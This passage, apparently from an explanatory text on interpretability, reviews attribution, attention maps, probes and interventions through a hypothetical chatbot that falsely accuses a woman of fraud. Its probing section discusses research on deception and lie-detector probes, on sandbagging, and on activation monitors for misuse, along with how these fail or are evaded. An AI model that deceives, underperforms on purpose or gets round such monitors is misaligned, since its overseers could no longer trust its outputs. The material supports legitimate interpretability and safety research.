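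If there had been only one report, and the rerun had brought the probability down to 0.01, the dependence would be real, but the mechanism would still be unknown. Rewording the input can rule out some possible mechanisms. If the report says "found guilty" instead and " convicted" remains just as likely, the model can't simply have copied the word. But no set of input scores identifies the computation that led from the sentence to the token.

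Last, the top-ranked sentence is a true statement in an accurate report about someone else, so calling it the reason for the output wrongly suggests that it needs fixing. Attribution can rank only what is in the context, so it gives no score to the sampler's temperature or the missing check on criminal accusations.

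## Attention maps: what the weights show and what they leave out

Attribution relates a context to the probability of an output without looking inside the network. Attention maps show the attention weights inside the network during an actual run, so a map looks like a record of how the court reports led to the word " convicted".

### From formula to heat map

A head first converts the activation at each position into two shorter lists of numbers, a query and a key. The weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well the query at position i matches the key at position j:

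sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₘ), summed over all positions m ≤ i

Here d is the number of entries in a query. The second line is the softmax function, this time over positions instead of tokens. The head then multiplies each weight by the vector vⱼ = xⱼ · W and adds up the results.

A heat map plots only the weights. It has a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position, and a brighter cell means a larger weight. Some tools draw lines between words instead. Each map covers one head in one layer, so one text produces 144 maps in the smallest GPT-2 and 672 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

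In the Berg example, the model computes the probability of " convicted" when "was" is the last token in the context, so the relevant row of the attention map is the one for "was". The row for " convicted" is computed one step later, after the sampler has drawn that word, and helps predict " of".

### What a weight leaves out

Suppose a head at "was" gives a weight of 0.9 to "trial" and 0.1 to "convicted" in one of the reports. If the vector v has a length of 0.1 at "trial" and 5 at "convicted", their contributions have lengths of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. "Convicted" therefore contributes more than five times as much as "trial", even though its cell in the attention map is dimmer.

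Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer that analyses text instead of generating it. A marker that separates paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06), and their vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of the average. Differences as extreme as those in the example are therefore more likely to involve punctuation and markers than words like "trial". The map also doesn't show a vector's direction, and a long vector can point in a direction that makes " convicted" *less* likely.

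Some positions, called attention sinks, collect weight almost regardless of what the text is about. Su, Zhang and colleagues report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no position holds anything relevant. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the vectors' lengths, so putting most of the weight on very short vectors leaves the activation nearly unchanged.

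Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace sinks to the way attention averages vectors, an effect that a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks amplify. They created sinks at positions they chose, so a bright column in an attention map can be a by-product of the architecture. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites evidence that the sink encodes global information that affects the output, so ignoring sinks altogether would be risky.

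In Berg's case the first token is at the start of the system prompt. An investigator who added up the weights for each part of the context might blame the operator's instructions only because they include that token. Removing the first column and rescaling the rest can also mislead, by exaggerating small weights. If a head gave 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "trial" and 0.01 to everything else, "trial" would appear to have two thirds of the weight after rescaling.

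The labels on the map also leave information out. In the first layer, the activation at "trial" represents the word "trial" and its position. In later layers it also contains information that earlier heads have moved there. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each activation in BERT still came from the word at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The original word usually remained the largest single contributor, and a linear formula could still recover it from the last layer 93% of the time. The label "trial" therefore still applies in a late layer, but the activation might also contain the verdict, the defendant's name, or the fact that Berg was a witness, and a line to "trial" could have carried any of these.

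### Combining heads and layers

Nobody can read 672 maps at once, and influence often passes through several layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combines the maps into one:

Bₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

rollout = B_L · … · B₂ · B₁

Aₗ is the grid of weights in layer l, averaged over all heads, and L is the number of layers. I is a grid that keeps every position's content where it is, which represents each block adding its result to the existing activation. Multiplying the grids adds up the influence along every path through the layers. Suppose "was" attends to "trial" with weight 0.6 in layer 2, and "trial" attends to "convicted" with weight 0.5 in layer 1. Averaging Aₗ with I halves these weights, so this path gives "convicted" a share of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 in the activation at "was".

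Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared raw attention and rollout scores with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" marker. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a model that classified sentence sentiment, however, neither agreed much with gradient scores (0.09 and 0.13).

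Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats the "influence" it measures as a property of the rollout calculation, which may not match how the activations change. Averaging the attention heads also hides any single head that had a decisive effect.

In models that generate text, rollout also gives early tokens high scores by default, because every position can draw on the first tokens but only a few can draw on the last. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and tested how well it found the relevant words in a question-answering dataset. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

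*AtMan* also points out that rollout ignores the output probabilities. This is a serious limitation in Berg's case, because the model computes the probabilities of " convicted" and " a" from the same activation at "was". The attention weights would have been identical if the sampler had drawn the truthful token, so neither rollout nor any single map can explain why " convicted" had a probability of 0.30 and " a" had 0.55.

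Feed-forward blocks don't appear on the map at all. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, split the score that a token receives before the final softmax:

score of token = part from the embedding + parts from attention blocks + parts from feed-forward blocks

An attention map does not show what the feed-forward blocks do. If one of these blocks responded to "fraud" with a stored association between fraud and convictions, it could have raised the score of " convicted" without producing a line on the map.

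The same paper divides the attention parts among the input words and subtracts the scores for a named alternative. For "A report about the Impressionists has", the method showed that GPT-2 relied on "report" to choose "has" over "have". Across several grammar tests, its scores matched the known evidence better than deletion and gradients did. The words that determine the correct form tended to contribute less when the model chose the wrong one. An investigator could use this approach to measure how much the word "witness" reduced the advantage of " convicted" over " a". However, it counts only what each block adds directly to the score, so it misses how a feed-forward block can change what later heads carry.

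### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took the claim that attention explains an output to mean that the words with high weights are responsible for it. They tested this by checking whether the weights agree with other measures of importance and whether very different weights lead to a different output.

Most of the models tested read a text with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, and applied one attention layer before giving an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was only 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that didn't mix information between words before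 applying attention, the film-review correlation was about 0.67, which suggests that mixing caused much of the weak correlation.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and replaced only its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Similar results were common across the datasets, with some exceptions. When a model recognised diabetes from clinical notes, changing the weights often changed its answer, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

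Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by their effect on the decision, whatever had happened in earlier layers. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier chose a different category. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Some of this is due to the same redundancy as in Berg's two reports. If three sentences in a post are about sport, deleting one doesn't change the topic.

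Redundancy can't explain everything, because other rankings did better on the same texts. When Serrano and Smith removed items in order of gradient, the decision often changed sooner than when they removed them in order of attention. This happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse in every model that mixed information between words. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

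Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free-standing numbers, although a network computes them with parts that were trained together. Finding a separate set of weights for each text doesn't show that any one model would produce them all. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't make it false. They added that if an explanation only has to be plausible, people should judge whether it is.

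In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter found some support for both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions. They first fixed all weights to be equal. On news articles this barely lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy (from 0.964 to 0.960), so the task didn't need attention and couldn't test it. On diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with these weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the original weights contained useful information about which words matter. Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, although less dramatically than Jain and Wallace's method, and the simpler network usually scored much lower with the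 new weights than with the original ones (0.503 on diabetes).

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the last result should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". That concession seems more important than their paper's title for someone investigating a particular accusation. The simpler network shows that attention weights are informative on average over a dataset, but an investigator needs to know what one output depended on. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more practical objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why attention needs to be faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

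All three papers used classifiers, mostly with a few possible answers and one or two attention layers. A chatbot chooses among many thousands of tokens and has dozens of layers, so their numerical results don't apply to it. But one of the arguments does apply to transformers. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a text is sufficiently longer than the list of numbers an attention head works with, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. In BERT, 66 tokens are enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the head's own queries and keys might never produce those alternative weights.

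### Moving attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, started from the idea that small words and punctuation relay information along a sentence. If so, giving them more attention should help a model use earlier context. They added a constant δ to the score sᵢⱼ in every head and layer whenever position j held an article, a preposition or a punctuation mark. They did this in the text-generating models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

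At the highest setting, average attention to these positions rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (a 16% increase) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama (24%), so the change moved only a small part of all attention. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant improvement. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points when the relevant context was 10 to 30 tokens away and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero.

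Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes processing instead of controlling it, and that small words matter because of what the model computes at their positions. Their experiment is evidence against using average attention to judge a word's importance, but it does not fully support their conclusion. They confirmed the increase only for words five tokens back, so the change may not have taken effect at longer distances. They also report the results as changes in "degradation", which the paper formally defines only for attention, so it is unclear what behaviour the percentages measure.

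In a separate test, the models had to recall one of four invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, the smaller Llama ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84%. Llama's attention fell more steeply with distance, so its lower score is what one would expect, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what attention would predict. More surprisingly, both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention to distant tokens is weaker. The spacing between the names also changed with the distance, which may account for some of the improvement.

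The models were small, had no chat training and processed ordinary encyclopaedia text, not harmful statements. Raising attention to every comma in every head is also weak evidence about a single head that copies one word.

### Heads that copy

Attention weights are much more informative about heads that copy tokens from the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models a question they could answer only from that sentence. They counted a head as copying when its largest weight fell on a token in the hidden sentence and the model produced that same token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied in this way. In each of the four model families they studied, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

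The attention maps identified these heads, but Wu and colleagues had to switch them off to show that the models needed them. The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and a model without its retrieval heads fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off about 5% of all heads, chosen by retrieval score, pushed every model below 50 on the test, while switching off random heads did much less damage.

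Retrieval heads behaved differently in two kinds of error, and the difference could help diagnose cases like Berg's. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it extracted the wrong passage, they were active but concentrated on the wrong part of the text. If the chatbot's retrieval heads at "was" concentrate on "convicted" in a report, it may have copied another person's verdict. If they concentrate on the first token, the accusation may come more from associations learned in training.

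Induction heads suggest a more specific hypothesis. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a report contains "the defendant was convicted", an induction head at "was" could raise the probability of " convicted" only because "was" appears in both sentences. This could happen even if the model did not confuse Berg with the defendant. Changing the report to "the court found the defendant guilty" would test this hypothesis.

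*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by disabling parts of the model. A map can narrow the search from hundreds of heads to a few, which saves a lot of work.

### The bright line to "fraud trial"

Suppose an investigator shows Berg's lawyer a map with a bright line from " convicted" to "fraud trial" in one of the reports. If the line starts at the token " convicted" itself, it can't explain the accusation, because the model computed those attention weights after the sampler had chosen the word. The investigator has to check whether the software labels each row with the token the model has just read or with the one it is about to produce.

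If the line really starts at "was", with a weight of 0.7 on "trial", then this head took 70% of its mixture from the activation at "trial". That doesn't establish that the head made the accusation more likely. Suppose a calculation like Ferrando and colleagues' shows that the information from "trial" raised the score of " convicted" by 1.2 and the score of " a" by 1.5. The information behind the brightest line on the map would then have raised the score of the truthful answer by 0.3 more than that of the accusation.

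Even if the numbers were reversed, the lawyer couldn't tell from the line whether the chatbot had mistaken Berg for the defendant. That depends partly on what the activation at "trial" contained about who was convicted, and an attention map doesn't show what activations contain.

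## Probing: the difference between information a model holds and information it uses

Probes can detect information that attention maps don't show. An investigator might use one to check whether an activation contains the fact that Berg was only a witness.

### Training and reading a probe

The most common kind is the linear probe. It takes the activation h at one position and layer and computes a number between 0 and 1:

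p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The list w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To build a falsehood probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs the language model on each, and saves the activation at a chosen place, such as the last token. An algorithm then adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

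Suppose an investigator runs a falsehood probe on the chatbot's answer. At " convicted", w · h + b is 2.2, which the sigmoid converts to a reading of 0.9.

The chance that a statement with a probe score of 0.9 is false depends on how common false statements are. If half of the training statements were false, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in a hundred of the chatbot's statements is false, and nothing else differs, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

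The token position at which a probe reads the activation matters, as position does on an attention map. A reading at " convicted" might help explain why the model then wrote "of fraud", but investigating the choice of " convicted" itself requires reading the activation at the preceding token, "was".

### What a reading of 0.9 could mean

The activation may encode that the accusation is false, and this may influence what the model writes. Or it may encode the falsehood without affecting the output. The probe may instead have learned to detect something that tended to accompany false statements in its training data, such as crime vocabulary or a very confident tone.

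Two tests help tell these cases apart. An investigator can run the probe on a true sentence with the same topic and style, such as "The defendant was convicted of fraud". The investigator can also remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the output probabilities change.

| What the probe reads | Reading on the true sentence | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
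| Falsehood, which the model uses | Low | Output probabilities change |
| Falsehood, which the model doesn't use | Low | Little or no change |
| Topic or style | High | Hard to predict, since the model may use the topic |

If the chatbot did use information about falsehood, that information would probably make the accusation less likely. Removing the direction at "was" might then raise the probability of " convicted" from 0.30 to, say, 0.45. A model that follows an instruction to deceive could instead use the same information to make the accusation more likely.

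### Controls for the probe

A probe learns from examples, so its success may reflect its own learning and not the model's. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, which the word kept in every sentence. If "convicted" received label 7, for instance, it had label 7 everywhere. No language model has any reason to encode such labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

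selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 97% on real grammar labels and 92% on random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% would prove little. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, but were more selective.

Researchers still use such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for one simple task were almost 100% accurate with the real labels and about 50% accurate, which is chance level, with shuffled ones. But high selectivity doesn't rule out the topic explanation. Activations do encode the topic, so a falsehood probe that relies on crime vocabulary could still pass the control.

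Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from a limited set of simpler inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input.

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, not because the models had stopped encoding the relevant quantity. The models still encoded most of the information available. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's score covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

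Garg also rechecked the well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and their users' demographics. Some held up, but the text alone explained much of the evidence for others.

In Berg's case, a classifier given only the text might also label the accusation false, because both trial reports describe her as a witness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists passages that contain the answer among the known confounds for this kind of probe. The probe would have to outperform a classifier given the same pages to show that the model had identified the accusation as false.

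### Unfamiliar data

Probes often do very well on examples like those they trained on and badly on others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe on Gemma-3-4b-it correctly classified 99.6% of new prompts from the collections used in training. On HarmBench, a collection of only harmful prompts that it had not seen, it identified 29.5%. A probe on the larger Gemma-3-27b-it, trained on a different collection, identified none of them.

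Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns, so they trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without using the model's activations. It scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, and mostly above 95%. This shows that word counts are enough to pass the usual test, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on them.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Gemma-3-4b-it probe classified only 24.4% of the rewritten prompts from one collection as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, this rose to 82.7%. The probes had apparently learned the typical wording of harmful requests in these collections. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained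 alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role play and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe reached 0.606, while one trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 with the same model. Restricting the probe to directions that another language model rated as likely to generalise raised its score on an insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, but helped much less with sandbagging.

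Truth probes may vary in the same way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only in one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that adding a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement. The statement about Berg comes after two pages of premises, so an investigator can't assume that a probe trained on isolated sentences about cities and chemical elements will work on it.

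### Sarcasm, role play and unlikely words

A probe that reliably detects false statements may still be unable to distinguish lies from other false statements. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In some tasks, the model made sarcastic remarks, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or took the role of an actor rehearsing a student's invented excuse. The probes labelled between 87% and 100% of these answers deceptive.

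The two probes flagged fewer than 36% of answers in which the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line, so false content alone wasn't enough to trigger them. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other 4%, although both were supposed to detect the same thing. Gupta and colleagues restrict their conclusion to these two probes. A falsehood probe would be right to flag most of the sarcastic remarks, because they are false, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a sign that the model intends to deceive.

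*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier designs for truth, lie and deception probes, and each failed at least one test. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)", which broke the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which followed it. Nearly all the probes had learned to associate truth with following instructions, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful (AUROC below 0.4).

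Another test separated truth from likelihood. True answers are usually more likely than false ones, so a probe can do well by recognising unlikely text. Some of the probes did poorly once the researchers made the false answers more likely. In the Berg example, " convicted" had a lower probability than " a", so a probe that had learned to recognise unlikely words might read 0.9 at " convicted" even if the activation contained nothing about whether the accusation was true.

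Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with extra examples in which the model was told to give wrong answers. The probe scored perfectly on all three of their tests for such confusions. It also had an AUROC of 0.976 when the model played characters such as flat-earthers and true and false answers followed the same system prompt. They had designed the training data to avoid these particular confusions and expect that others remain.

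A low probe score can mislead too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied models that received a secret, either 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn which of the two to track. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they contained the truth.

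The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the secret appeared in the prompt, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it. Berg's role as a witness also appears in the context, so the chatbot's activations might still have contained that fact even if the falsehood probe had output 0.1.

### Removing what the probe reads

Better training data can show what a probe detects, but not whether the model uses it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing the information and observing how the model's behaviour changes. For a single direction, the removal is a short calculation:

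h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] · w

The new activation h′ has no component along w, so the probe gives the same output for every text. The model then continues its computation from h′. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found that a probe could easily read a property that BERT hardly used for its predictions.

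The investigator could do the same at "was" and see whether the probability of " convicted" changes from 0.30. Removing a random direction for comparison would show how much of any change comes merely from disturbing the activation. If the probability doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because other directions can carry a copy of it. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing one direction is not a test of necessity.

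In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true, and used an established truth probe. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, to split the activations into features, which are directions that often have a meaning people can name. They ranked these features first by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

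The researchers removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. In the held-out test, they ranked the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half.

| Features removed | Answers changed, main test | Answers changed, held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 8.5% |
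| Random | 1% | 1% |

The difference between the first two groups is much smaller on the held-out test, which is fairer. Some difference is expected, because the researchers chose the first group partly for its influence on the output. But ranking features by influence alone worked poorly, since removing the top 16 changed only 5.4% of answers.

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use something along it. But the result undermines the habit of treating the features that match a probe most closely as the cause of the output. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model and one layer, and its questions allow only two answers, so its percentages wouldn't apply to an open-ended answer about Berg.

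### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that a model may comply with an instruction even when its activations correctly mark the instruction as harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

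Models answer some harmful requests despite their training. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests resembled those for harmful requests that the model refused, but at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. So the activations at the earlier position mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the later position mostly reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

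Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from such groups of activations. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse it, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusals whether the directions did different things. They therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. The model normally said "No". It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still said "No" when they added the refusal direction. When the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

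These opposite effects are good evidence that the directions do different things. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a typical refusal word. A reader raised a similar objection under the researchers' online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely.

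Later work supports the separation between the two directions better than it supports the steering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgements. It seemed to reverse 23% of a Llama model's, but reversed none in a more carefully controlled test. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the two directions varies from layer to layer. It also extended the method to the tokens of the model's own response, on the hypothesis that a model may still represent harmfulness while generating a harmful answer.

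That hypothesis comes closest to Berg's case, where the user asked a harmless question and got a harmful answer. But experiments on harmful requests can't establish that the chatbot recognised its own sentence as defamatory. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may differ between kinds of harm, so a direction taken from questions about bombs might not detect defamation. Still, their results show that the accusation doesn't prove the chatbot failed to recognise the harm.

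### Probes as monitors

An operator who only wants to block false accusations can use a probe without knowing whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe only has to score false accusations higher than other answers. Suppose a thousand users ask about Berg and 300 of the answers falsely accuse her. A probe that flags 90% of the accusations and 5% of the other answers would stop 270 accusations and hold up 35 harmless answers.

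Google uses probes in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They need little extra compute because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so if one token scores 10 and 999 others score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. An operator averaging scores over a long answer would miss a single " convicted" for the same reason. Taking the highest score instead avoids this problem.

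The Gemini researchers (Kramár and colleagues) also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

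Choosing a probe for a specific purpose can also help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on true statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The wording of these prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the layer or the choice of statements.

Across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best-matched probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. For one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with prompts about that kind of dishonesty raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers picked the matches after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. But in tests on synthetic data, matched probes often beat the standard one even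 when the researchers chose them before seeing the results.

This suggests that Berg's operator should train a probe on false criminal accusations rather than rely on a general lie detector. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that each new kind of harm needs its own training data, policies and evaluations, and that it is still unknown whether its probes would transfer to other deployed systems. A monitor can also rely on a shortcut, such as crime vocabulary, that later stops working, so the operator has to keep testing it on new conversations.

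### Knowledge and intent

On its own, the reading of 0.9 shows only that the activation at " convicted" resembled those for the false statements in the probe's training data more than those for the true ones. It does not prove that the chatbot knew the accusation was false, though Berg's lawyer might want to present it that way. If the probe also gives low readings for true sentences about the defendant and does better than a classifier that sees only the text, there is a good case that the activation encoded the falsehood. Showing that the model used this information would require a removal test on this same answer.

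*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Coherence would mean, for example, that a probe that gives a high reading for "Berg was convicted" gives a low one for "Berg was not convicted". A probe's reading of one sentence can't meet these criteria, so it isn't enough to show that the model knows something.

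Von Klinski and colleagues use a simpler, behavioural standard. They say a model has a default belief if it consistently gives the same answer when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and they check this by asking five times. If someone asked the chatbot about Berg five times with the operator's prompt and the same pages, the chance of at least one accusation would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. By this standard, the chatbot probably has no settled belief about Berg for the accusation to contradict.

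Without the pages, the model may have no relevant information about her. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that truth probes need a third category for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. A probe that can only choose between true and false still scores such a statement, and the score may suggest high confidence.

Intent is even harder to establish. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, how it affects people, and why it does it. They argue that claims about intent need the last kind, which could come from changing the incentives and checking whether the false statements change with them. A detector for intent would also need testing on clear examples, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough answers they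 can confidently label deceptive or honest. Until they do, they can't measure how often a reading of 0.9 from such a detector would be right.

Sampling also limits what a probe can show in Berg's case. A probe at "was" would give the same reading in the 550 of 1,000 runs that continue with " a" as in the 300 that accuse her, so it can't reveal an intention that only the accusing runs had. Only the accusing runs have an activation at " convicted", but even a perfect probe there could show only that the model encoded the error after making it.

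## Interventions: testing whether something inside the model caused the output

To intervene inside a model, a researcher changes part of the network's state while it processes a text, lets the rest of the computation continue, and checks whether the output probabilities change. If they do, the output depended on that part. In one such intervention, Elazar and colleagues removed a probe's direction from an activation to see whether the model used that direction.

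### A matched run for Anna Berg

The investigator needs a second run to compare with the one in which the chatbot accused Berg. This second run has to use a different context. With the same context, the two runs would be identical up to "was", even if the chatbot happened to answer "a witness" in the second.

Suppose both reports say "The court convicted him of fraud", and the investigator replaces "convicted" with "questioned" in each. With the edited reports, the probability of " convicted" after "was" falls from 0.30 to 0.01, the probability of " a" rises from 0.55 to 0.84, and the chatbot answers "a witness". The original and edited contexts have the same number of tokens, so every position in the original run has a counterpart in the matched run.

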